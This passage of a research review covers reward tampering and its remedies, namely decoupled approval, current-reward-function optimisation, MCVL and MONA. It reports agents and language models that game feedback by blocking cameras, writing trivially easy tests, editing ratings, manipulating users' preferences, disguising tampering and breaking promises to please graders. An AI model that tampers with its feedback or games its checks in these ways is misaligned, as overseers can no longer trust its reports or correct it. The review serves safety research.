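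They do not explain why ordinary approval succeeded as often as it did. One likely reason is that each action led to a random spread of next states. Where the spreads were similar, the average corruption would have been similar for all four actions, so the choice between them would have depended on true approval.

### Learning from demonstrations

An agent can also learn without numerical scores by copying a demonstrator. Uesato and colleagues tried two versions. In offline imitation, the demonstrator chose every action during training, and the agent learned to predict those choices. This often fails when the agent later reaches situations the demonstrator never met. DAgger addresses the problem by letting the agent choose 90 per cent of the training actions while it learns what the demonstrator would have done.

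With secure demonstrations, both agents tampered in 8 per cent of Unlock Door episodes and had an average return of 14.0, slightly higher than DA-PG's. These figures do not show how imitation performs when the feedback can be tampered with, because the agents could not corrupt the demonstrations they learned from.

When the demonstrations came through registers, DAgger's return fell to roughly half and offline imitation's to about a quarter. If the comparison is with the Unlock Door figures, those returns are around 7 and 3.5. The researchers largely blame the register's encoding of actions as integers, which means a displaced block teaches the agent the wrong action.

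The agent took no actions during offline training, so an incentive to tamper cannot explain the result. Its poor return came from corrupted training data, and a register better suited to storing actions might have prevented much of the corruption. Uesato and colleagues planned to return to the question with a better design.

They still see one advantage in approval. Standard imitation treats every wrong prediction alike, but an approver can give very different scores when a choice matters and nearly equal ones when it doesn't, so training concentrates on the important choices.

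### An approver that had already solved the task

The approver in these experiments was the Q-network of the secure-reward agent, not a person. That agent had learned Unlock Door from the true rewards before the other agents started training. An action's approval score was the network's estimate of the return that would follow it, minus the average estimate for all the available actions. If three actions had estimates of 12, 11 and 10, their approval scores would be 1, 0 and −1.

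This approver was tampering-agnostic. Moving the blocks had never changed its rewards, so it would score a push badly only for wasting time. DA-PG's low tampering rate therefore did not come from an approver that discouraged tampering, which is the strongest feature of the Unlock Door experiment.

The same choice made the test easier in another way. Approval was accurate, consistent and available at every step, and it came from an agent that could already do the job. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from such scores despite corruptible blocks, but not that designers could produce scores that good for a task they had no secure way to teach.

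Even this approver was imperfect, because its estimates assumed that the agent would act well from the next step onwards, which agents often don't do during training. Ideally, Uesato and colleagues would have scored each action by what the current agent would do next, but the approver would then have had to keep adjusting to the agent, and people might find such scores hard to give.

A person giving one score per second would need more than three years without a break to rate the roughly 100 million training steps. The researchers were studying the behavior agents settle on and did not try to reduce the amount of feedback needed. They point to other approval-based systems that learned Atari bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, and which also learned from unrated experience.

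Those systems did not use decoupling. Decoupling makes a human supervisor's work harder because they have to imagine what a queried action would have done, whereas they can often see the result of an action the agent has just taken.

### What Seek-Avoid can and cannot settle

In Seek-Avoid, the approval-trained agents almost never tampered:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
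|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |

These results look better than those from Unlock Door, but they are weaker evidence for decoupling. Ordinary approval did as well as decoupled approval, and DA-QL had the highest tampering rate.

The approver accounts for the difference, because in this task the researchers had trained it with a tampering penalty, and it taught the agents to stay away from the blocks. To apply the penalty, the researchers had to know exactly when tampering had occurred, which a designer outside a simulation would not know. Decoupled approval is meant to work without this kind of help. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether the penalised scores removed the incentive to tamper for ordinary approval agents in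 this task or only made tampering harder to discover.

Without the penalty, both the approvers and the agents that learned from them tampered often. The paper does not report whether the decoupled agents tampered less than the ordinary ones.

This missing comparison matters because the published figures fit two explanations. The approvers had learned from secure rewards and had no incentive to tamper, so their frequent tampering suggests that the objects in Seek-Avoid lay where an agent could hardly avoid knocking the blocks. Decoupled agents that copied the approvers' preferences would then knock the blocks too, which would not contradict the theory. But if the decoupled agents tampered much more often than their approvers, the method failed in one of the two REALab tasks.

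In Seek-Avoid, where there was almost no tampering, ordinary approval Q-learning still collected much less than the policy-gradient agents, and decoupling and the correction still raised its return. Part of DA-QL's higher return in Unlock Door may therefore have been unrelated to tampering. The comparison is rough, because ordinary approval Q-learning in Seek-Avoid was the one case where returns varied by more than 1 between runs.

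### Replications and reuse since 2020

As of December 2026, nobody outside the original project appears to have published a replication of these experiments or trained agents in REALab. When Kumar and colleagues announced the work, they called REALab "our internal platform", so an outside group would probably have to build its own version. That does not explain why nobody else has tested decoupled approval, because DA-PG differs from an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm only in drawing the query separately, and the two-action and random environments need no 3D simulator.

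Later work has mostly used the idea in theory. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a general approach to what it calls delicate states, parts of the world that designers do not want an agent to have a reason to influence. In decoupled approval, the delicate state is the mechanism that generates the reward. Africa and Ting tested a different form of decoupling as a remedy for language models, in which they kept the grades that models gave themselves out of the reward. Their models had no separate query action.

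The most closely related experiments are on MONA, a method that Farquhar and colleagues describe as similar to decoupled approval, with weaker assumptions. In one test, they produced approval in a way they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second step approved or refused the loan based on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. To score each rewrite, they had a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting reward as approval.

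The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. This does not refute decoupled approval, because the score depended on how the agent's own text affected the frozen model, whereas in REALab the approver judged a query that the agent need not have carried out. The result shows that an approver who judges actions by their observed outcomes can bring the problem back, even when the agent optimises myopically.

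*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) partially replicates MONA in a gridworld where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. It reports 91.5 per cent reward hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA with a perfect approver. These figures confirm the published result, but they come from data the original team had released, not from a new training run.

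Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approver with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. Nobody has done this with decoupled approval. The best of these runs showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the perfect approver. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient optimisation, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. With so little training, the agent also had little chance to learn reward hacking.

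## When would decoupled approval fail?

Decoupled approval relies on the corruption being the same whatever the agent asks about, and on the approver ranking actions correctly. Its strongest guarantee covers only agents that store a separate value for every action. Uesato and colleagues accept these limits and leave most of the work on them for later.

### Actions that raise only their own score

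Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the observed feedback only for queries about that action. For example, the assistant might edit its ratings software so that file edits always get the highest score while every other action keeps its untampered score.

Decoupled approval can fail in the two-action example if the bonus of 10 is changed to arrive only when the agent both tampers and asks about tampering at the same step. The approver still gives the honest action 1 and tampering 0, and the agent still tampers with probability p. A query about the honest action always returns 1, while a query about tampering returns 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 10p. Training therefore favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1.

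For DA-PG, the expected change in the log-odds of tampering becomes p(1 − p)(10p − 1), compared with −p(1 − p) in the original example. The average update makes tampering rarer when p is below 0.1 and more common when p is above it, so the agent drifts towards either never tampering or always tampering. An agent that starts by choosing evenly between the two actions would learn to tamper. Decoupling still helps an agent that starts below 0.1, because under ordinary approval tampering receives 10 and the other action receives 1, however rarely the agent tampers.

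DA-QL can also settle on either action. Suppose it explores by choosing at random on 10 per cent of steps. If the honest action has the higher estimate, the agent tampers on 5 per cent of steps, and its estimate for tampering approaches 0.5. If tampering has the higher estimate, the agent tampers on 95 per cent of steps, and that estimate approaches 9.5. The importance-sampling correction doesn't prevent this, because it only compensates for how often the agent asks about each action, and here the scores are biased.

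Other violations of the assumption do less harm. In the same example, tampering could affect that step's score in several ways:

| Effect of tampering on the score | Average for an honest query | Average for a tampering query | When training favours tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10, whatever the query | 1 + 10p | 10p | Never |
| Replaces it with 10, whatever the query | 1 + 9p | 10p | Never |
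| Reverses its sign | 1 − 2p | 0 | p above 0.5 |
| Adds 10 to queries about tampering | 1 | 10p | p above 0.1 |

Replacing every score with 10 is not additive, but the honest action stays ahead by 1 − p, where p is the probability of tampering. An agent that tampers 95 per cent of the time would learn slowly, since the lead is only 0.05, but it would learn in the right direction.

### Is it enough for such actions to stay rare?

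Uesato and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the method could still be safe with high probability if the agent is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandising action at each step. In the modified example, the probability of choosing that action would have to be below the approver's preference for the honest action divided by the bonus, which is 1/10. With a bonus of 1,000, the limit would fall to 1/1,000.

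The limit on p also falls if the tampering action is nearly as good as the honest one. If the approver scored the tampering action 0.9 instead of 0, training would favour it once p passed 0.01. For example, an assistant's message might do what the user asked and also flatter the user into rating such messages highly. Such messages would be hard to keep rare, because the user has good reasons to approve of them.

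Chance can also push an agent over the limit. An agent with p = 0.05 will occasionally tamper and ask about tampering at the same step. One such step would raise p above 0.99 with a learning rate of 1, but only to about 0.055 with a learning rate of 0.01, and the honest queries that follow would usually bring that smaller increase back down. The conjecture is therefore more plausible at low learning rates.

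Even rare tampering can defeat decoupled approval if its effect lasts. Suppose a single act of tampering permanently adds 10 to all later scores for tampering. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of tampering at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once within 100 steps, and a 99 per cent chance within 500. After the first act of tampering, a query about tampering returns 10 and a query about an honest action returns 1, whatever action the agent takes. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah makes the related point that not reinforcing tampering is probably enough if each act does a little damage, but comes too late if a single act is unacceptable.

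Queries themselves could also corrupt the feedback. Kumar and colleagues allow the assistant to query the user in natural language. If the assistant's actions are messages, the user has to read a proposed message to score it, so a persuasive message could earn its bonus without being sent. Feedback on a query about that message would then average 10 more than the message deserves, rather than 10p more. Human-in-the-loop approval, where the user approves an action before the assistant takes it, would not help either.

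### Could REALab have exposed the failure?

REALab could not have produced this kind of bias directly, because its registers shift every score alike, whichever action the score is about. Uesato and colleagues nevertheless doubt that their assumption strictly holds there. They don't explain why, but the physics could violate it in two ways. The provider places the offset block according to the score, so the block's position depends on the query, and an agent walking past may hit it after one score and miss it after another. An agent that moves the query register can also change which action the approver scores. DA-PG's 6 per cent tampering rate in Unlock Door suggests that small, haphazard departures like these did not matter, but it doesn't show what would happen with an action that reliably raises its own score.

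A designer could build that test by giving each action its own pair of blocks, so that an agent could raise the score for "push" without changing the scores for other actions. The two-action environment would be even easier to adapt, since it needs only a different corruption function. Uesato and colleagues did not run that version.

### What the approver has to know

The proofs assume that approval is accurate. If the approver ranks a harmful action first, decoupled approval will train the agent to take it.

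An approver can easily avoid rewarding tampering if the assistant asks about overwriting its ratings file. But if the assistant describes the same action as "free some disk space", an approver who doesn't know which files are involved may give it a good score. Decoupling doesn't protect against this, since the mistake is in the true feedback.

The difficulty of judging an action that the agent never carries out depends on the action's size. A person can easily say whether a robot should go to the sink, but not whether it should turn its elbow three degrees. The larger actions that Uesato and colleagues expect in real systems are therefore easier to judge, but they have more consequences for the approver to foresee.

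The approver must also foresee delayed effects, because a myopic agent never learns about them from its own experience. In Unlock Door, collecting the large apple ends the episode. An approver who forgot this might give the highest score to heading straight for the large apple, and the agent would then earn 10 and leave the small apples behind in every episode. An agent that added up secure rewards could discover that gathering the small apples first earned more, but the myopic agent would receive the same mistaken score each time.

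Uesato and colleagues point to two proposals for helping the approver: amplification, in which the trained agent helps with the evaluation, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. No decoupled approval experiment has included either one, and both would give AI systems another way to influence the person whose scores train them.

Approval can also be easier to corrupt than reward. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who reads inaccurate news. The supervisor may approve of actions they would reject if they knew the facts, while a reward based on their bank balance stays accurate. Switching from reward to approval removes the need for far-sighted optimisation, but it makes the training signal depend on what the supervisor believes.

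### Slow changes in the supervisor's judgement

A user's beliefs and preferences may change gradually. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that steers its user towards addictive games or clickbait, which satisfy the user quickly and make later preferences easier to meet. The assistant could also persuade the user to distrust the sources most likely to criticise it. Kumar and colleagues define the task by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, so ratings changed by manipulation count as corrupted feedback even if they are sincere.

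When they wrote, it was uncertain how strongly algorithms influence people in practice. They cite evidence that recommendations change how much people say they enjoyed films and jokes. But most large experiments on recommendation algorithms and political polarisation had found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

Decoupled approval removes one reason for an agent to change the user's preferences, since a myopic agent gets no credit for making the user easier to please. But the agent still learns from the user's current preferences. If an early, innocent recommendation leaves the user a little fonder of games, queries about games score a little higher, the agent recommends more of them, and the user grows fonder still. The agent need not seek influence for this to happen. The cycle is a form of the lasting self-aggrandising action, spread over many small steps, and nobody would see a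 single moment at which the feedback broke.

An approver with fixed judgement, such as a frozen network, would prevent this drift. The approver in REALab was fixed in this way, so the experiments could not have revealed the drift.

### From tables to networks

DA-QL's convergence proof does not cover neural networks. DA-PG's main result does, but it describes the direction of training, not how the network will behave in situations it was not trained on.

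A network's shared parameters also weaken the conjecture about rare actions. Suppose an agent gets high approval for picking up apples, and its network represents "pick up the apple" and "pick up the block" in similar ways. Training on apples could then make block-lifting more common without any queries about blocks. If lifting a block were self-aggrandising, ordinary good training might push p over the limit.

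Uesato and colleagues ask whether an agent trained with checks that prevent all tampering could still have incentives to tamper. They suggest starting with linear function approximation, where states share parameters but the mathematics is manageable. Their definition of convergence incentives deliberately ignores generalisation, so proving that an algorithm has no such incentive to tamper cannot answer the question.

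The experiments also cannot show why an agent ignores the blocks in a familiar room, because the frozen networks were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. The agent may have learned to leave the blocks alone, or it may have learned a route to the apples that happens to avoid them.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that agents trained with model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO usually don't want whatever their algorithm maximises, although talk of incentives can suggest that they do. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward explicitly.

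On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and carrying rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but its decisions come from those habits, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. It might avoid the button, because pressing it would train those habits away.

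Turner argues that the usual convergence theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that the agent tries every action often enough, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The claim that training selects for high reward does not rule it out either. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, training selects equally for reaching the goal and, if the goal is the only red object, for reaching red objects.

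Turner's view is compatible with the tampering in REALab. He accepts that an agent that presses the reward button by chance early in training will press it more, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the consequences. The REALab researchers instead moved the blocks closer so that agents would find them. The policy-gradient agent trained on ordinary approval, which was based on PPO, tampered opportunistically. A habit of grabbing nearby blocks and a desire for high readings explain this behavior equally well.

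The replies to Turner's essay focused on more capable systems. Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour that strategy. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task first and then, once it understood its situation, avoid the exploration that would change its goals. Christiano thought this could work only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Richard Ngo, who worked on both of the 2020 DeepMind papers, agreed that agents may learn other goals before training converges, but thought Turner had greatly overstated his case.

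Both sides have a point about variety in training. Turner conceded that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking helps in every task while a habit such as spotting rubbish helps in only one. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this in a toy setting, where more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports Turner's point about correlates. In its simplest experiment, a tabular policy trained on a fixed reward function gained traits that were not part of the function if they tended to accompany rewarded actions, and lost traits that tended to accompany unrewarded ones.

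The most direct evidence comes from language models. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed their starting point. Language models learn from text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the outset. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the two preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

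A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it was given any documents, so they mainly made it more honest when it believed honesty would score well.

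This counts against the idea that thoughts about reward stay secondary in trained models. It does not show that the late snapshot was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and completion. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader to serve another goal, such as avoiding modification.

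Uesato and colleagues' results on decoupled approval hold whichever side of the dispute is right, because they concern the algorithm's updates rather than the agent's goals. But the results do not show whether a network that earns high approval has learned to do the task or to obtain high scores, since it would behave the same way in either case as long as the approver's scores reward the task.

Shah hopes that removing the incentive to tamper could stop a reasoning system before its first attempt. This depends on the system reasoning from what its training algorithm reinforces. A network that had come to value the scores themselves could move an unfamiliar register the first time it understood what the register did, and a later update that did not reinforce the act would not undo the tampering.

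## Which other remedies have been tested on trained agents?

Decoupled approval changes which action the agent gets feedback about. Researchers have also tried changing how an agent judges its plans, which experiences it learns from, and how many future steps its training takes into account. They tested these remedies mostly in gridworlds, and each requires the designer to supply something that ordinary training doesn't need.

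### Judging plans by the present reward function

Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent scores every future state with its current reward function, even if its plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the reward function, such as the two special squares in Rocks and Diamonds, and let k be the present step. The two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

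ordinary agent: R(sₖ₊₁, θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂, θₖ₊₂) + …

current-reward-function agent: R(sₖ₊₁, θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂, θₖ) + …

Suppose a grid holds one diamond and three rocks, and the reward function currently counts a diamond as +1 and a rock as −1. An agent could change the rock reward to +1 and deliver all four objects. An ordinary agent expects 4 per step from this plan because it scores the result with the altered function. A current-reward-function agent scores the same result with the current function and gets 1 − 3 = −2. It therefore delivers only the diamond, which scores 1.

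Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to make the general argument. Two chains of arrows lead from an ordinary agent's action to its later rewards. One runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. The other runs through the later reward function. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this second chain because the agent calculates its later rewards with the present reward function, which its action comes too late to change.

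The agent may still want to protect its reward function from change if it expects a new function to alter its later choices. In one version of the gridworld, the reward function starts by wrongly favouring rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that takes into account that its aim could change avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its aim will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The second design lets people fix mistakes but gives the agent no reason to guard the function against accidents.

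The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other programs can read the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

This remedy does not stop an agent from falsifying the information that the reward function uses. The self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver would still score highly even if its reward function were intact. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be hard if they are the internal state of a neural network.

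Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a small experiment in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, their account of an earlier version of the 2021 paper. The agent moves in a grid where it can push words that state the rules, a mechanic taken from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent did not tamper and was far more successful at collecting diamonds.

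That agent learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and followed the one that matched the current rule. The designers had told it how to read the rule, so it never had to work out what its reward depended on. If it pushed the word by accident, it would start pursuing rocks.

### Screening experiences before learning from them

Most agents receive reward as a stream of numbers and have no reward function to consult. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea to such agents. Their method, MCVL, has the agent learn a model of its reward and use its current estimates to decide which new experiences (each a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state) to learn from.

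1. The agent compares the reward it observed with the reward its model predicted. If the two are close, it stores the experience and carries on.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps, typically 5,000 in the gridworlds. Only one copy's training includes the new experience.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores it with its present reward model, plus its present Q-value for whatever comes after the simulation ends.
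4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

Suppose the house robot steps into the shower and observes a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it expected. The copy that learns from this experience stays in the shower permanently. The robot's current reward model still values showering at 0, so this copy scores lower than the one that keeps cleaning, and the robot discards the experience.

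This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent tampering. One update barely changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the agent's estimates already favour the corrupt reward.

They also proved that if every estimated score is within ε of the true return, the agent never accepts an experience that would lower its true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so it doesn't rule out many small losses adding up.

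### Seven tasks, ten runs each

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds: Absent Supervisor, Tomato Watering, Rocks and Diamonds, and a new one called Box Moving, in which the agent can earn a false bonus by moving a box the wrong way. They also added false rewards to three simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo:

- Reacher, a robotic arm, got a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if pressing a hidden button.
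- Ant, a four-legged walker, got a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, which imitates an overloaded motion sensor.
- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, got a bonus for dipping its front while running fast, which imitates a speed sensor too close to the ground.

The experiments compared MCVL with the same algorithm without screening and with an agent trained on the true reward, running each method ten times per task. The unscreened agents exploited the false rewards. MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of the agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, though its average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

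MCVL needs starting data that contains no tampering. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent in versions without the bucket, the switch or the false bonus. For Absent Supervisor, they used a version where the supervisor was always present. For the robots, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the false rewards. In Box Moving, all ten runs succeeded after only 300 steps of this initial training, but without any, MCVL did no better than the unscreened agent.

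Absent Supervisor is easier than it sounds when the agent starts training with a permanent supervisor. The agent learned that the yellow tile always carries a penalty of 30, and then rejected experiences without the penalty. Whether it rejected them depended on how its network treated an empty supervisor square, which it had never seen before. When the researchers drew ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, the agent rejected these experiences less consistently.

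Tomato Watering exposed the same weakness as the GPS example. An agent that predicts what it will see with a bucket on its head predicts a board full of watered tomatoes, which its reward model scores highly. MCVL worked there only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the tomatoes' real state, which tampering would otherwise have hidden.

### How much did the forecasts add?

A simpler method, without forecasts or rejections, did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed reward, so corrupt rewards could not affect what it learned. This agent matched the one trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks.

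Of the other two tasks, only Absent Supervisor gives a fair comparison, since MCVL had the special world model in Tomato Watering. There, the frozen model led to much worse behaviour, and nine of its ten runs fell below the worst run of the agent trained on true reward. In one Ant run, the agent also exploited errors in the frozen model. The forecasts therefore seem to matter most when the starting data covers the task incompletely, but the clear evidence comes from one gridworld.

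In a version of Box Moving where the bonus did not conflict with the task, MCVL's forecasts led it to keep every experience, and it learned the best policy. A simpler filter that discarded every unexpected reward also lost useful information and never reached the best performance.

Screening slowed training on the robots by a factor of 1.8 for Reacher, 3.0 for Ant and 4.2 for HalfCheetah. In every task except Box Moving, the method scored the copies in the true simulation rather than in a model the agent had learned. Outside a simulator, an agent would need its own model of the world, accurate enough to rank honest behaviour above tampering.

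MCVL cannot repair a reward that was wrong from the beginning. Opryshko and colleagues point out that if the boat-race agent had already learned to value hitting targets, it would accept experiences that taught it to circle in the lagoon.

They also examined the older idea of penalising an agent for deviating from a trusted policy. For each gridworld, they calculated whether any penalty strength would rank the agent trained on true reward above both the trusted policy and a tampering agent. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked in any of the ten runs, because a penalty strong enough to rule out tampering also ruled out improving on the trusted policy. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how they calculated it. They did not train agents with these penalties.

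### MONA and the blocked camera

MONA also trains agents myopically, on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Unlike decoupled approval, it gives the agent feedback about the action it has just taken, so it protects only against tampering that needs an early step to set up a later gain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld adapted from one that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. On a four-by-four board, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. The designers want only one box in the hole, and their hidden score deducts 1 for the second.

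Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the blocking route takes 20. The honest agent's observed and true scores are both 0.94. The blocking agent's observed score is 1.80, but its true score is −0.20. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

In the published PPO runs that Heath later examined, the ordinary agent behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent almost always did.

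MONA might have succeeded only because its agents never tried blocking the camera. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as when trained from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs but reported that all three were similar.

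Another experiment separated the effects of myopia and approval, which the REALab results could not. Agents without any approval had to optimise over more steps to solve the task at all, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval. Myopia prevented the tampering, while good approval made the myopic agent able to do the task well.

As the horizon lengthened, agents went from failing the task, to doing it as intended, to blocking the camera. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before blocking became worthwhile. Outside a gridworld, a designer would not know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the horizon conservatively.

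In Camera Dropbox, the learner received approval directly from the value function of a policy that already solved the task as intended. In environments like REALab, where approval passes through objects the agent can move, MONA would not remove the agent's incentive to push a block already within reach.

### MONA with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, so the agent could weaken the check on its own code.

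Under ordinary training, an agent that wrote its own tests learned to make them easy to pass. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA used the same scores but did not let the reward for passing the tests influence how the agent wrote them. Agents trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on separate tests they never saw. They had tried easy tests during training, but the updates did not reinforce that behavior.

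The experiment was artificial in two ways. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The experiment also had only two steps, so tampering could start at only one point.

In the loan task, the agent should ignore nationality, and no method that did so could get more than 70 per cent of decisions right. With a reward of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, that gives an average reward of 0.4. MONA reached about this level, and ordinary training exceeded it by using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

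### What does MONA cost?

In the loan experiment, MONA missed out on reward that the ordinary agent collected, though the designers did not want that reward. The loss would be more serious if the overseer could not recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, because an overseer would have scored it badly.

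The MONA paper proves that the performance loss is bounded if the approval is good enough. When approval equals the long-term value of each action under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. But all three published environments contain an exploit, so the experiments do not show how much performance MONA loses when the reward is correct. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and advised closer monitoring instead.

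The approver must also judge an action before seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. In the least safe, the overseer waits until the episode ends and scores the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Practical systems may need to let the overseer see some of an action's results before scoring it. In a discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' summary, a reader worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that only looked good to its judges. Rohin Shah, who worked on MONA, replied that an overseer who approved a wrong click could approve going back at the next step. He also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action to avoid simple errors. That would help with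 wrong clicks but also let an action influence its own score, for example by putting a false message on the screen.

Heath's learned approvers raise a different problem. Each score was the predicted probability that the agent would behave as intended minus the predicted probability that it would block the camera. Training the second predictor requires examples that someone has already identified as tampering. Building an approver this way therefore loses MONA's main attraction, which is that the overseer does not have to recognise tampering.

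### What each remedy has to be given

| Remedy | What designers must supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Accurate scores for actions the agent may not take | Actions that raise only their own score |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | A reward function the agent can apply to imagined futures | False information reaching that function |
| MCVL | Starting data without tampering, and a way to simulate future behaviour | Tampering that the agent's early estimates already favour |
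| MONA | Far-sighted scores that do not depend on how the plan turned out | Tampering completed in a single step |

Nobody has compared these remedies in the same environment. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training, and Opryshko and colleagues did not test either kind of approval. REALab could provide clean starting data for MCVL. Agents there never discovered tampering when the blocks were far away, so a designer could collect the data with the blocks at that distance and then move them closer. But an MCVL agent would also have to simulate a 3D room well enough to score its two copies, and Opryshko and colleagues tested a learned simulation only in Box Moving.

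The personal assistant would be a harder case for all four remedies. Its designers could collect clean ratings before giving it access to the ratings file, and MCVL might then reject the first suspiciously perfect score. But if the user's tastes shifted a little with each recommendation, each rating would be close to the reward model's prediction. The assistant would then store the experience without checking it, and its reward model would drift along with the user's tastes.

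## Do language models tamper with feedback they can reach?

Language models have tampered with their feedback in several experiments since 2024, at rates from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of attempts. The rate depended heavily on how much reward honest work earned and on whether the model had already seen examples of cheating.

When developers train a language model to write code, a program usually computes the reward by running the model's answer against a set of tests. If the model can edit the test file, that file is like the blocks in REALab, because the reward passes through it. In other experiments, the model could reach a grading script, the code of its own reward function, or a score it gave its own work. The REALab agent had to get to a block and push it in the right direction, whereas a language model can tamper just by writing different text, the same kind of action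 it uses to do the task.

### Rare edits to the reward code

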